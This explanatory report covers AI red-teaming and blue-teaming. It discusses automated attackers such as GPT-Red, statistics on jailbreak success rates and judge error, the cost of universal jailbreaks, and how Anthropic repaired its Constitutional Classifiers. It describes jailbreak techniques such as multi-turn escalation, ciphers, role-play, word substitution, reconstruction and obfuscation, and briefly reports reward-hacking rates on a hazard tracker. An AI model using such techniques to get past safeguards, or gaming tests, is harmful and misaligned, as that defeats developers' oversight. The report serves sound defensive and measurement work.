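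OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's announcement, reports one-sixth as many failures on its hardest test of direct prompt injections as its best commercial model had four months earlier. In a direct injection, the attack is in the user's own message. The size of the gain depends heavily on the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct injections written by GPT-Red | 0.05% succeeded |
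| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a public contest | Under 4% succeeded |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | The model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| Strong attacks and settings kept out of its training | The model resisted more than 50% in every group, and 89% in the best |
| Human attacks from the same contest | None succeeded, after a person corrected one error by the judge |

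Attacks in one of the held-out groups may still have worked nearly half the time, even though the first result alone makes the problem look almost solved. The researchers say that no model can get a perfect score on some of the tests, because those tests contain errors and ambiguities. They also tested the model without the filters and other safeguards that surround it, so real attackers should succeed less often.

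These comparisons cannot show how much of the gain came from GPT-Red, because successive commercial models differ in many ways. A smaller controlled experiment gives better evidence. Wallace and colleagues trained one defender against a fixed attacker, another against a fixed attacker that could revise its attacks, and a third against an attacker that learned through self-play. The third defender improved fastest and became the most robust.

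OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, and outsiders cannot repeat them with GPT-Red because the company will not release it. Jessica Ji of CSET told MIT Technology Review that the results "look very promising", but she was commenting on OpenAI's results, not reporting an independent test. Outsiders can attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods. Dziemian and colleagues have published software for running their contest scenarios, though they withhold most of the successful attacks.

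### People and programs on the same tasks

In OpenAI's copy of the contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test and revise its attacks on the target. Trial and error therefore explains part of GPT-Red's lead, and its training explains the rest.

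The figure for the human contestants is hard to interpret. The announcement describes it as a share of scenarios, while Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate. An average over individual attacks would understate what the contestants achieved together, because only one of them has to succeed. Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not try.

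A larger comparison comes from Crucible, a website where people practise attacking AI systems by extracting hidden text from them. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The researchers work for Dreadnode, which built the site. When users automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked by hand.

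In one successful automated session, a program sent 614 requests to a chatbot with access to a database. The last request misspelled the name of a forbidden table, and the chatbot revealed the table's contents while stating that the request was not permitted. Few people would have kept trying after hundreds of refusals. In another challenge, someone working by hand succeeded on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game. Overall, successful users took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation.

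Neither figure shows how much automation would help a given tester. Users chose their own method, so the people who wrote programs may have been more skilled or more determined. People who could solve a challenge in two minutes had no reason to write a program, which makes working by hand look faster. The researchers also had to guess which sessions were automated, partly from the number of requests. Their first rule classed any session of ten or fewer requests as manual, which would include people who gave up almost at once. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 requests and manual ones 8, so the difference in success may be largely due to persistence.

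Mulla and colleagues recommend that people find promising ideas and then use programs to explore variations on them. The advice is sensible, but their results offer little direct support for it. Users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%. The combined group may have done worse because they faced harder problems, since people often switched methods after the first had failed.

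### When the target is more capable than the attacker

In both comparisons, people attacked targets of a fixed ability. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how attacks fare as the target improves. They tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using four methods in which a language model imitates human tricks such as role-play or gradual escalation. Safety-trained models often refuse to attack others, so the researchers first trained the refusals out of 22 attackers. For each pair, they counted how many of 50 harmful requests succeeded within 25 attempts.

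They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. For most targets, success fell slowly as the target's score approached the attacker's, then quickly once the target had overtaken it. If $s$ is the success rate and $\delta$ is the gap in ability, the researchers' curve has the form

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = a + b\,\delta$$

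They measure the gap by converting both exam scores the same way as $s$ and subtracting the target's from the attacker's. The values of $a$ and $b$ differ between targets. Suppose $a$ is 0, $b$ is 2, and the attacker scores 62% on the exam. The attacker then succeeds 50% of the time against a target that also scores 62%, 11% of the time against one that scores 82%, and 2% of the time against one that scores 92%.

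If this pattern holds, each new generation of models will be harder for people to jailbreak by hand, because models improve faster than people do. The researchers forecast this by treating a human as an attacker who scores 89.8% on the exam. Meanwhile, criminals can use each new open-weight model as a better attacker against older systems still in service.

The forecast for people is the weaker part of the study. Exam scores are a rough measure of skill at persuasion, and an attacker's success in the study tracked its scores in subjects such as psychology more closely than its scores in science and engineering. People's ability also isn't fixed if they can use the latest models in their attacks.

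Dziemian and colleagues also found that a model's ability does not by itself determine how well it resists attacks. Four early versions of Meta's Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores predicted, which the researchers attribute to heavy safety training. Similarly, GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, only one release behind GPT-5.6, yet most of its attacks on GPT-5.6 failed after OpenAI trained the newer model on attacks of that kind. A widening gap in ability between attacker and target may make attacks harder, but developers cannot rely on it instead of training models against attacks.

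### What people still add

People still choose which flaws a program looks for, as DeepMind's researchers did with Gopher. A program with no way to detect bad medical advice will not report any, no matter how many conversations it runs.

People also seem to be better at some kinds of attack. GPT-Red has had less training on long conversations, images and jailbreaks than on other attacks. MIT Technology Review reports that it is weak at attacks that require a back-and-forth with the target, which people handle easily. Panfilov and colleagues list several strategies that people discovered but automated methods do not naturally produce, including spreading a request over many messages and putting it in the past tense. These strategies worked on many models.

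For now, OpenAI uses both people and programs to search for flaws. In one approach, it gives GPT-Red an attack that a person invented and has it search for variations. The program might never have reached the original idea, but it can find out how many versions still work much faster than a person could.

People may find it harder to check the results as models improve. OpenAI warned in its 2024 account of its red-teaming that testers will need more specialised knowledge to judge answers in advanced subjects.

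## Measuring what a test found

A large campaign can produce thousands of attacks and answers. To compare two models or check a repair, organisers usually reduce these to an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. The rate depends on how many tries each attack had and how often the judge was wrong, and many studies leave one or both unclear.

### One try and ten tries

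Suppose a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests, once each, and gets 12 harmful answers. The attack success rate is 12%, but very different models could produce that result. One might have a 12% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives any one of the requests. Another might always give harmful answers to the same 12 requests and never to the other 88.

Repeating the test separates them. If request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each independent try, the share of $N$ requests that succeed at least once in $K$ tries is, on average,

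$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right]$$

In ten tries, the first model answers about 72% of the requests at least once (1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup>), while the second still answers 12%. A model between these extremes might have a 24% chance of answering half of the requests and no chance of answering the rest:

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every request 12% of the time | 12% | 72% | 99.8% |
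| Answers half the requests 24% of the time and the rest never | 12% | 47% | 50% |
| Answers 12 requests always and 88 never | 12% | 12% | 12% |

These models need different repairs. If the same 12 requests always work, the developer can look for what they have in common. That approach won't help if every request works occasionally, and someone using a simple script to resend requests will eventually get an answer to almost anything. Testers therefore need to keep the results for each request as well as the average.

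The threat model determines which column matters. The result of one try is a fair guide to what happens when an ordinary user asks once and accepts the answer, but an attacker can keep asking for new answers.

### When two rates can be compared

Comparing a one-try rate with a many-try rate causes confusion. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) say a comparison is fair only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and each measures it accurately. They compare this to medicine, where nobody would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate.

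They found this mistake in a widely cited study by Huang and others. It compared greedy coordinate gradient, which uses a model's weights to search for suffixes, with a new method that leaves the request unchanged and varies settings such as temperature. Against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, the new method scored 89% and the gradient search 31%. But the gradient search got one answer per request, while the new method got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

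Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much the settings mattered by collecting 49 answers to each request under every setting. When they counted one answer per request, the success rate was about 20% under almost every setting. The rate rose with temperature if they instead counted a request as successful when any of its 49 answers was harmful. Raising the temperature made some requests less likely to succeed and gave a small chance to many others that had almost none before. The average barely changed, but a request with a small chance of success often succeeds at least once in 49 tries.

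Repeating a plain request can therefore rival a sophisticated attack. A study by Chu and others gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 tries per request, but sent the plain requests used for comparison only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times at a high temperature, 83% succeeded at least once against a small Llama 2 model. The best jailbreak in the original study scored 88% against that model, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a new attack works should show that it succeeds more often than repeating the plain request.

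A rate can also mislead when some of the requests are harmless, because a model that answers them has not failed. Chu's 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests about political activities and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two requests that plainly broke no rule. Models had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak, which was a sign that some might be harmless.

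### When the judge is wrong

People cannot read hundreds of thousands of answers, so testers usually have a language model judge them. It can miss a real failure or flag a safe answer. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of real failures that the judge catches and $f$ the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags, the reported rate will on average be

$$R = t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

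Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 2% of them are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the 20 harmful answers, which is 18, and wrongly flags 5% of the 980 safe ones, which is 49. It reports 67 failures, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and 73% of its flags are false. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.9%, so a large improvement looks small. As models get safer, the share of false flags rises, because fewer of the answers are harmful and the judge keeps flagging some of the safe ones.

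A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

$$\alpha = \frac{R-f}{t-f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or 2%. To learn the error rates, she needs people to label a sample of answers from each model she compares. Chouldechova and colleagues show why each model needs its own sample, using an example of two models that both fail half the time. Their judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, yet its labels give a failure rate of 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because more of its mistakes about the second model are false alarms. In tests of a real model, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, researchers noticed that their judges often mistook one of its safe ways of responding for harm, which rarely happened with other models.

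The attack method can also affect the judge. A gibberish suffix may confuse a model into producing a muddled answer that looks like compliance but contains nothing harmful. The judge then wrongly counts the attack as a success.

The more times testers try a request, the more likely they are to get a false alarm. Suppose a model never fails, and a judge wrongly flags 5% of its safe answers. If the judge's mistakes are independent, then after ten tries at each request it will have flagged at least one answer for about 40% of the requests. When testers report the best result of many tries, people should check the answers that the judge counted as successful attacks.

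### One message or a conversation

Success rates also depend on whether the attacker can respond to a refusal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared 15 closed models from five companies under single-turn attacks, which consist of one message, and multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts over a conversation. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. They used 30,090 single messages and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. These are some of the success rates:

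| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |

The rankings changed considerably. Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning were almost level on single messages, but in conversations Nova 2 Lite had the lowest success rate of all 15 models and Grok the highest. A buyer who saw only the single-turn scores would have had no reason to prefer either. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode roughly halved its multi-turn rate, so a result for one configuration of a model may not hold for another.

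The results for Amazon's models are odd because an attacker who can send several messages could always begin with the best single one, and so should do at least as well. The most likely explanation is that the two tests used different attacks, some of which happened to work better on particular models. If so, the difference between the table's columns reflects the choice of attacks as well as the length of the conversation.

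Small differences in the multi-turn column are also unreliable. Cisco held about 97 conversations with each model and counted an average of 4.8 attacks per conversation. It calculated its margins of error as if every attack were independent, but attacks in the same conversation share a history, so the true margins are probably wider. Even on Cisco's assumption, the margin is about three percentage points for the seven models that scored between 11% and 16%, which is too wide to rank most of them. The gap between 8% and 88% is far too large to be sampling error.

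Conley and Chang chose difficult prompts, so the rates do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. They took the verdicts from Cisco's existing data without rechecking them, and they give no error rates for the judge. They also tested the models without the filters that a finished product would have. Chang told Help Net Security, in *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, that such guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it".

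An average over all multi-turn attacks can hide which of them benefit from a conversation. At the middle difficulty levels of *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, forged receipts led to one unpermitted transfer in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Attacks that falsely claimed authority succeeded five times in 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 times in 17,666 multi-turn attempts. Almost all of the extra risk came from one technique in one cluster of sessions. A developer who saw only the average might limit the length of every conversation and inconvenience many users, whereas separate results for each technique would identify forged receipts as the problem.

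When a language model plays the attacker, testers also need to count the attacks it actually made. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes a test in which the attacking model refused to write three of its planned messages to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks succeeded in one of five conversations with Gemini and two of five with Claude Opus 4.6, but Gemini had faced fewer attacks. With only five conversations per model, a single success also changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

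### The cost of a first success

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one attack that works, so the effort needed to find it may matter more than the share of attacks that fail. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies measured this effort as the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. Over six months, that time rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models, although the testers still broke every system.

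FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, measures the effort in money. In July 2026 it launched a leaderboard that ranks models by how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that developers had usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the safeguards have improved but not how they compare with a competitor's.

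In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as a persona or a way of encoding text, and wrote software to combine them. Each combination, which they call a variant, can be used with any harmful request. The software assembled 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The team tested the variants on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

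Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the team used three stages for each model and domain:

1. It tried the variant on eight requests and dropped it if fewer than half succeeded.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again required at least half to succeed.
3. It ran the remaining variants on the domain's full set of 72 requests. A variant that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak.

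| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | Average cost of each, by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The models normally refused these requests, unlike Chu's. When the team sent each of the 360 requests ten times with no jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude answered none. Anthropic's system blocked all the plain requests before Claude could reply. The leaderboard therefore measures a provider's filters together with its model, whereas Cisco tried to measure the model alone.

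The $58 and $278 are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on the random search by the number of jailbreaks it found, but an attacker would stop at the first. Timm and colleagues estimate the cost of a first success separately, with a formula that amounts to

$$\text{cost} \approx c \times n \times \frac{1}{q} \times r$$

Here $c$ is the price of one query, $n$ is the average number of queries spent on each variant, and $q$ is the share of variants that work, so an attacker must try $1/q$ variants on average to find one that works. The last term, $r$, raises the cost when the successful variants are near-copies of one another, because they then expose fewer distinct weaknesses and give an attacker fewer ways to succeed.

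Suppose each query costs ten cents. The attacker tries every variant on eight requests, then tries the most promising tenth of the variants on 95 more. He uses an average of 17.5 queries per variant, which costs $1.75. If 5% of variants work, he needs to try 20 on average and pays $35. If the correction for near-copies is a factor of 2, the estimate becomes $70.

With FAR.AI's real data, the estimates run from $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 in four of the domains and from $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either model in biology, so it was wrong to suggest in its announcement that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The $58 is an average, and the technical report includes a jailbreak in it if the jailbreak works in at least one domain.

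The estimates also depend on how sensibly the attacker spends his money. Without the cheap first screen, the figure for Gemini in the cyber domain rises from $581 to about $6,200. All the estimates leave out the cost of building FAR.AI's software, which the attacker is assumed to have already, and the time of anyone who uses it. An expert could spend less on queries, since 77% of the hand-picked variants worked on Grok, compared with 6.3% of the random ones.

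FAR.AI's judge probably made the two weaker models look slightly safer than they were. The team had people label 600 answers and found that the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If it missed the same share for every variant, a variant would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to report 75%. So many variants passed on Grok that the judge must have missed a smaller share of jailbreaks from the strongest attacks, but its mistakes may have kept other variants just below 75%. We don't know how often it would miss a real jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, because the 200 labelled answers from earlier Claude and GPT models included no real jailbreaks.

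### No success in 1,000 tries

A search that finds no successful attacks still gives an upper bound on how common they are likely to be. If a share $p$ of all attack variants work, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.003. We can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the variants work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound after $n$ failures is close to $3/n$.

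The limit applies to whatever the testers counted. FAR.AI counted variants, so its limit is on the share of random variants that would succeed on at least 75% of the requests in some domain, not on how often the model gives a harmful answer. A variant that worked on 50 of the 72 requests would count as a failure, although it could help a criminal with most of what he asked. Sending more requests with the same 1,000 variants would not lower the limit, because the number of variants would stay the same.

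FAR.AI's building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so a limit of 0.3% still allows for some 300,000 universal jailbreaks among them. The 500 expert variants do not lower this limit, because one person chose them and they are not a random sample. The limit also does not cover attacks that adapt to a model's answers. FAR.AI left those out because of their cost, though it notes that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

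FAR.AI uses the same reasoning to estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. Where it found none, it calculates the cost as if it had found about three, and reports that finding one would cost more than $14,200. This figure is the same for every domain on the two strong models and for biology on the two weak ones, so it mainly reflects the size of the search. It is also an average over attackers who use this method, and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try.

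The organisation's claim of a more than hundredfold gap between models holds between the strong models and Grok 4.5, even at Grok's lowest estimate for a first success, $102. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose lowest estimate is $307, the gap is at least 46-fold.

### Severity, novelty and coverage

A success rate counts a crude joke the same as usable instructions for a poison. Severity therefore needs a separate measure, preferably scored by a judge who knows the subject. FAR.AI's judge checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether the instructions would work, so a detailed answer would still count as a jailbreak even if an error in the chemistry made it useless.

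*Fortress*, a benchmark from the AI training-data company Scale AI, grades answers more finely. A panel of language models compares each answer with a checklist written for that request and gives it a risk score. Fortress also pairs every harmful request with a similar harmless one and reports how often the model refuses the harmless ones, because a model could otherwise earn a perfect score by refusing everything.

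Another approach is to measure how much worse a model does under attack. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, reports a "resilience gap", which is the drop in a model's share of acceptable answers when testers add known jailbreaks. The same judges score the answers with and without jailbreaks, which makes the comparison fairer. But the gap can mislead on its own. A model that falls from 99% to 90% has a larger gap than one that falls from 60% to 55%, although it is much safer with or without the attack.

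Novelty is how much a finding adds to what the developer already knew. FAR.AI found 385 expert jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 and 63 random ones, but the expert variants did best in the same domains, and on the same models, as the random variants. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert had improved attacks on known weak points without finding different ones. That is partly a result of the design, because the expert had to use the same 67 building blocks as the software.

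Coverage is the range of harms, methods and users that a test included, and it depends on who builds the test set. A report of coverage should give the number of attempts in each category, because a result from a small sample can look like a finding. In Cisco's multi-turn test of 15 models, 46 of 75 attacks about murder succeeded (61%), as did two of 54 about bomb threats (3.7%). With about five attacks per model on most topics, the test could suggest where to look next but could not show which model was weak on which topic.

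Gray Swan, the company behind the large contests for attacking agents, reports its measures separately in a public tracker launched in December 2026. iAfrica reports that the Frontier Hazard Tracker covers 17 benchmarks, on which models differ widely. For prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with a 2.3% chance of compromise, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, with 94.3%. Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the highest rates of reward hacking, 62.8%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, 0.8%. A developer's good result on one hazard is therefore little guide to how its other models will do, or to results on other hazards.

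The prompt injection figures give the chance of at least one success in 15 tries. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, each try was a different attack. If all 15 were independent and equally likely to work, a figure of 94.3% would mean a success rate of about 17% per attack, and 2.3% would mean about 0.16%. The rates from Gray Swan's earlier contest on hidden instructions were for single attempts, so comparing them directly with the tracker's figures would make newer models look far more vulnerable than they are.

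Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself and controls their conclusions. It has also developed 12 safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection.

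## Blue-teaming and how a finding becomes a fix

However well a red team measures a flaw, it stays in the product until someone repairs it. Blue-teaming means building, running and repairing the defences of a model or system. At an AI company, blue-teamers train models to refuse harmful requests, adjust the filters, watch for misuse and decide what to do about the red team's findings. Their job differs from the red team's in several ways:

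| | Red team | Blue team |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find failures | Prevent failures and limit the harm they do |
| Burden of proof | One success proves that a flaw exists | No number of blocked attacks proves that the next will fail |
| Information | Often only inputs and outputs | Weights, filter scores and usage records, but not the attacker's next idea |
| Measure of success | New and serious findings | Attacks stopped, at a tolerable cost in refusals, computing and delay |

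Defence is difficult because even a rare success becomes likely when attackers can keep trying. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. They conclude that developers cannot rule out jailbreaks and should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

Defenders can improve their odds by choosing what to prevent. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon needs good answers to many questions, so one leaked answer may not help him much. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If the partial information were useless, his chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or 0.6%. The calculation assumes that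 the steps are independent and equally hard, and a real attacker might find a missing step elsewhere. But it helps explain why Anthropic, where the researchers work, concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which would help at almost every step.

### Joint teams and separate ones

In a purple team, attackers and defenders work on the same system together, so the attackers test each repair soon after it is made. Microsoft used repeated rounds of attack and repair, called break-fix cycles, on its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues think continuous purple-teaming may make a system harder to attack than a single round of red-teaming does, partly because a repair can introduce a new flaw.

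Attackers and defenders can also work for different organisations. Davies describes how his team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and on Anthropic's filters, reported them, and worked with the companies to fix the flaws. Both sides can also be programs. In systems such as MART, which Purpura and colleagues describe, the attacking model and its target adapt to each other, and developers can then use the strengthened target in a product. OpenAI's GPT-Red also supplies training data for newer models.

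Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, leaving fixes to the product teams, which have the resources to develop them. This is practical because one central team could hardly maintain the defences of more than 100 products. It also means that testers don't have to judge their own fixes. However, a product team that sees only the final report may make its fix too narrow, so the red team should attack the product again afterwards.

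### From a bad picture to a repair

Testers got past DALL-E's block on sexual images with "visual synonyms", and a milder example of the same trick shows the decisions a fix requires. Suppose an image generator refuses to draw a man lying in a pool of blood, but produces an equally gory-looking picture when a tester asks for a man asleep in a pool of ketchup.

The blue team first tries to reproduce the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that people can usually reproduce and explain a traditional security flaw and easily judge its severity. With a harmful output from a generative model, they may not know how often the prompt works, why it works or whether everyone would call the result harmful. The team therefore sends the ketchup prompt 50 times. If 20 of the pictures look like blood, the failure rate is 40%, and the team can judge a fix by how much it lowers that rate.

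Trying to reproduce a failure can also reveal an unexpected cause. During Anthropic's tests of its filters, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found a bug in the surrounding software, which retraining the filter would not have fixed. The bug had let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer.

Next, the team judges severity, which depends on what someone could do with the output and whether they could easily get it elsewhere. Developers and outsiders may disagree. In June 2026, Anthropic disputed the seriousness of a potential jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 that government officials had described to it. The company said the jailbreak essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It added that other models, including GPT-5.5, had the same ability and that defenders used it every day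 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Comparing a model with what is already available is a reasonable way to judge severity. But Anthropic had an interest in the answer, and if every developer reasoned this way, a flaw they all shared might never seem urgent.

The team varies the prompt to see how far the flaw extends. If ketchup works but jam and red paint don't, a narrow repair may be enough. If any red liquid works, the filter probably checks the request but not the picture.

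The team must also decide whether the picture breaks a rule, since a film student may have a good reason to want fake blood. Ahmad and colleagues describe this decision as a key challenge after a campaign. OpenAI checks whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, it must decide whether to write a new policy or change how it wants the model to behave.

The team can then make the repair at several layers:

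| Layer | Possible repair | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model to decline requests for disguised gore | The model may start refusing harmless requests |
| Filter on requests | Block "ketchup" in descriptions of people lying down | The next user asks for jam |
| Filter on outputs | Check each finished picture for apparent gore | Every picture takes more computing |
| System design | Have a language model rewrite risky requests before the generator receives them | Users may not get the picture they wanted |
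| Policy | Allow fake blood, but close accounts that use it to deceive | Some harm happens before anyone acts |

In DALL-E 3, OpenAI put a language model in front of the image generator. If a request broke the rules, this model was supposed to refuse it or rewrite it to comply.

A team may need more than one repair to fix a single flaw. After Microsoft's red team found an outdated component in a video-processing service, the product team updated the component and cut it off from network resources. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation limits what an intruder could do with an undiscovered one.

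Developers of open-weight models have fewer options. They can repair a flaw in the next version, but people can keep using the old one.

Before releasing a repair, the team checks for over-refusal, where the product now turns down harmless requests. The test needs harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a burger advert or a toddler with a messy plate. Even a thousand requests for landscapes would not expose the problem, because they would all succeed.

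### Keeping the finding as a test

The team also adds the successful prompts to a regression test, a fixed set that it reruns after later changes to check that old flaws have not returned. OpenAI builds such tests from red-teamers' prompts and their judgements of the answers. For DALL-E 3, open-ended testing exposed gaps in the safeguards against misleading pictures, sexual content and images of self-harm. OpenAI picked some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on the testers' examples. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model in front of the image generator had refused or sufficiently rewritten the forbidden prompts.

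Some findings lead to new tests. When red-teamers found that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as base64, OpenAI tested whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could then read. The testers of GPT-4o's speech mode had a wide range of voices and accents, and OpenAI used their recordings to help test whether the model's abilities and refusals held up across speakers.

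A regression test is easy to rerun, but a developer who also trains on its prompts may get a perfect score without fixing the weakness. Sharma and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts built with methods they had not used to vary the training data. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks got past jailbreak and prompt-injection defences that had held up in earlier tests.

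### Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to repair

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it repaired one defence, Constitutional Classifiers, over several rounds of attack. These are filters trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with acquiring restricted ones. A model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category, and software translates, rewords and disguises them to resemble jailbreaks. Anthropic trains one filter on the requests and another on the answers. The answer filter updates its score for forbidden content after every token and stops the answer if the score gets too high. To cover a new threat, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data.

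For the first large test, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (range 3,242 to 7,417), though the researchers warn that the estimate relies on what testers reported. The testers knew how the system was designed and had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if an automated judge found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in answers from a model without safeguards.

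None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five. The best reports often exploited the judge instead of the filters. Some testers reworded questions until they looked harmless, and others got answers that scored points by being very long.

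Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic did pay for partial success, and spent $95,000 on the programme in all. But his objection applies to the headline claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak, because that claim leaves out partial jailbreaks.

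The prototype was also too strict to release, because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the filters. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, a version covering chemical weapons raised Claude's refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. That is too few to distinguish from chance, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters increased the computation needed by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the work, reports that the filters cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

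Anthropic then invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced the prizes on the third day, so weaker incentives may partly explain the early failures.

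The most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with innocent ones. Participants had an advantage over real criminals because an automated judge told them whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix the gaps those people found. Still, the filters failed within a week, and a commercial product has to resist attacks for much longer.

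### Repairing the filters and cutting their cost

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) traced many of the remaining failures to two kinds of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the user breaks a request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble it. In an obfuscation attack, the model answers in code words that a filter can't decode from the answer alone. Both attacks exploit filters that check requests and answers separately.

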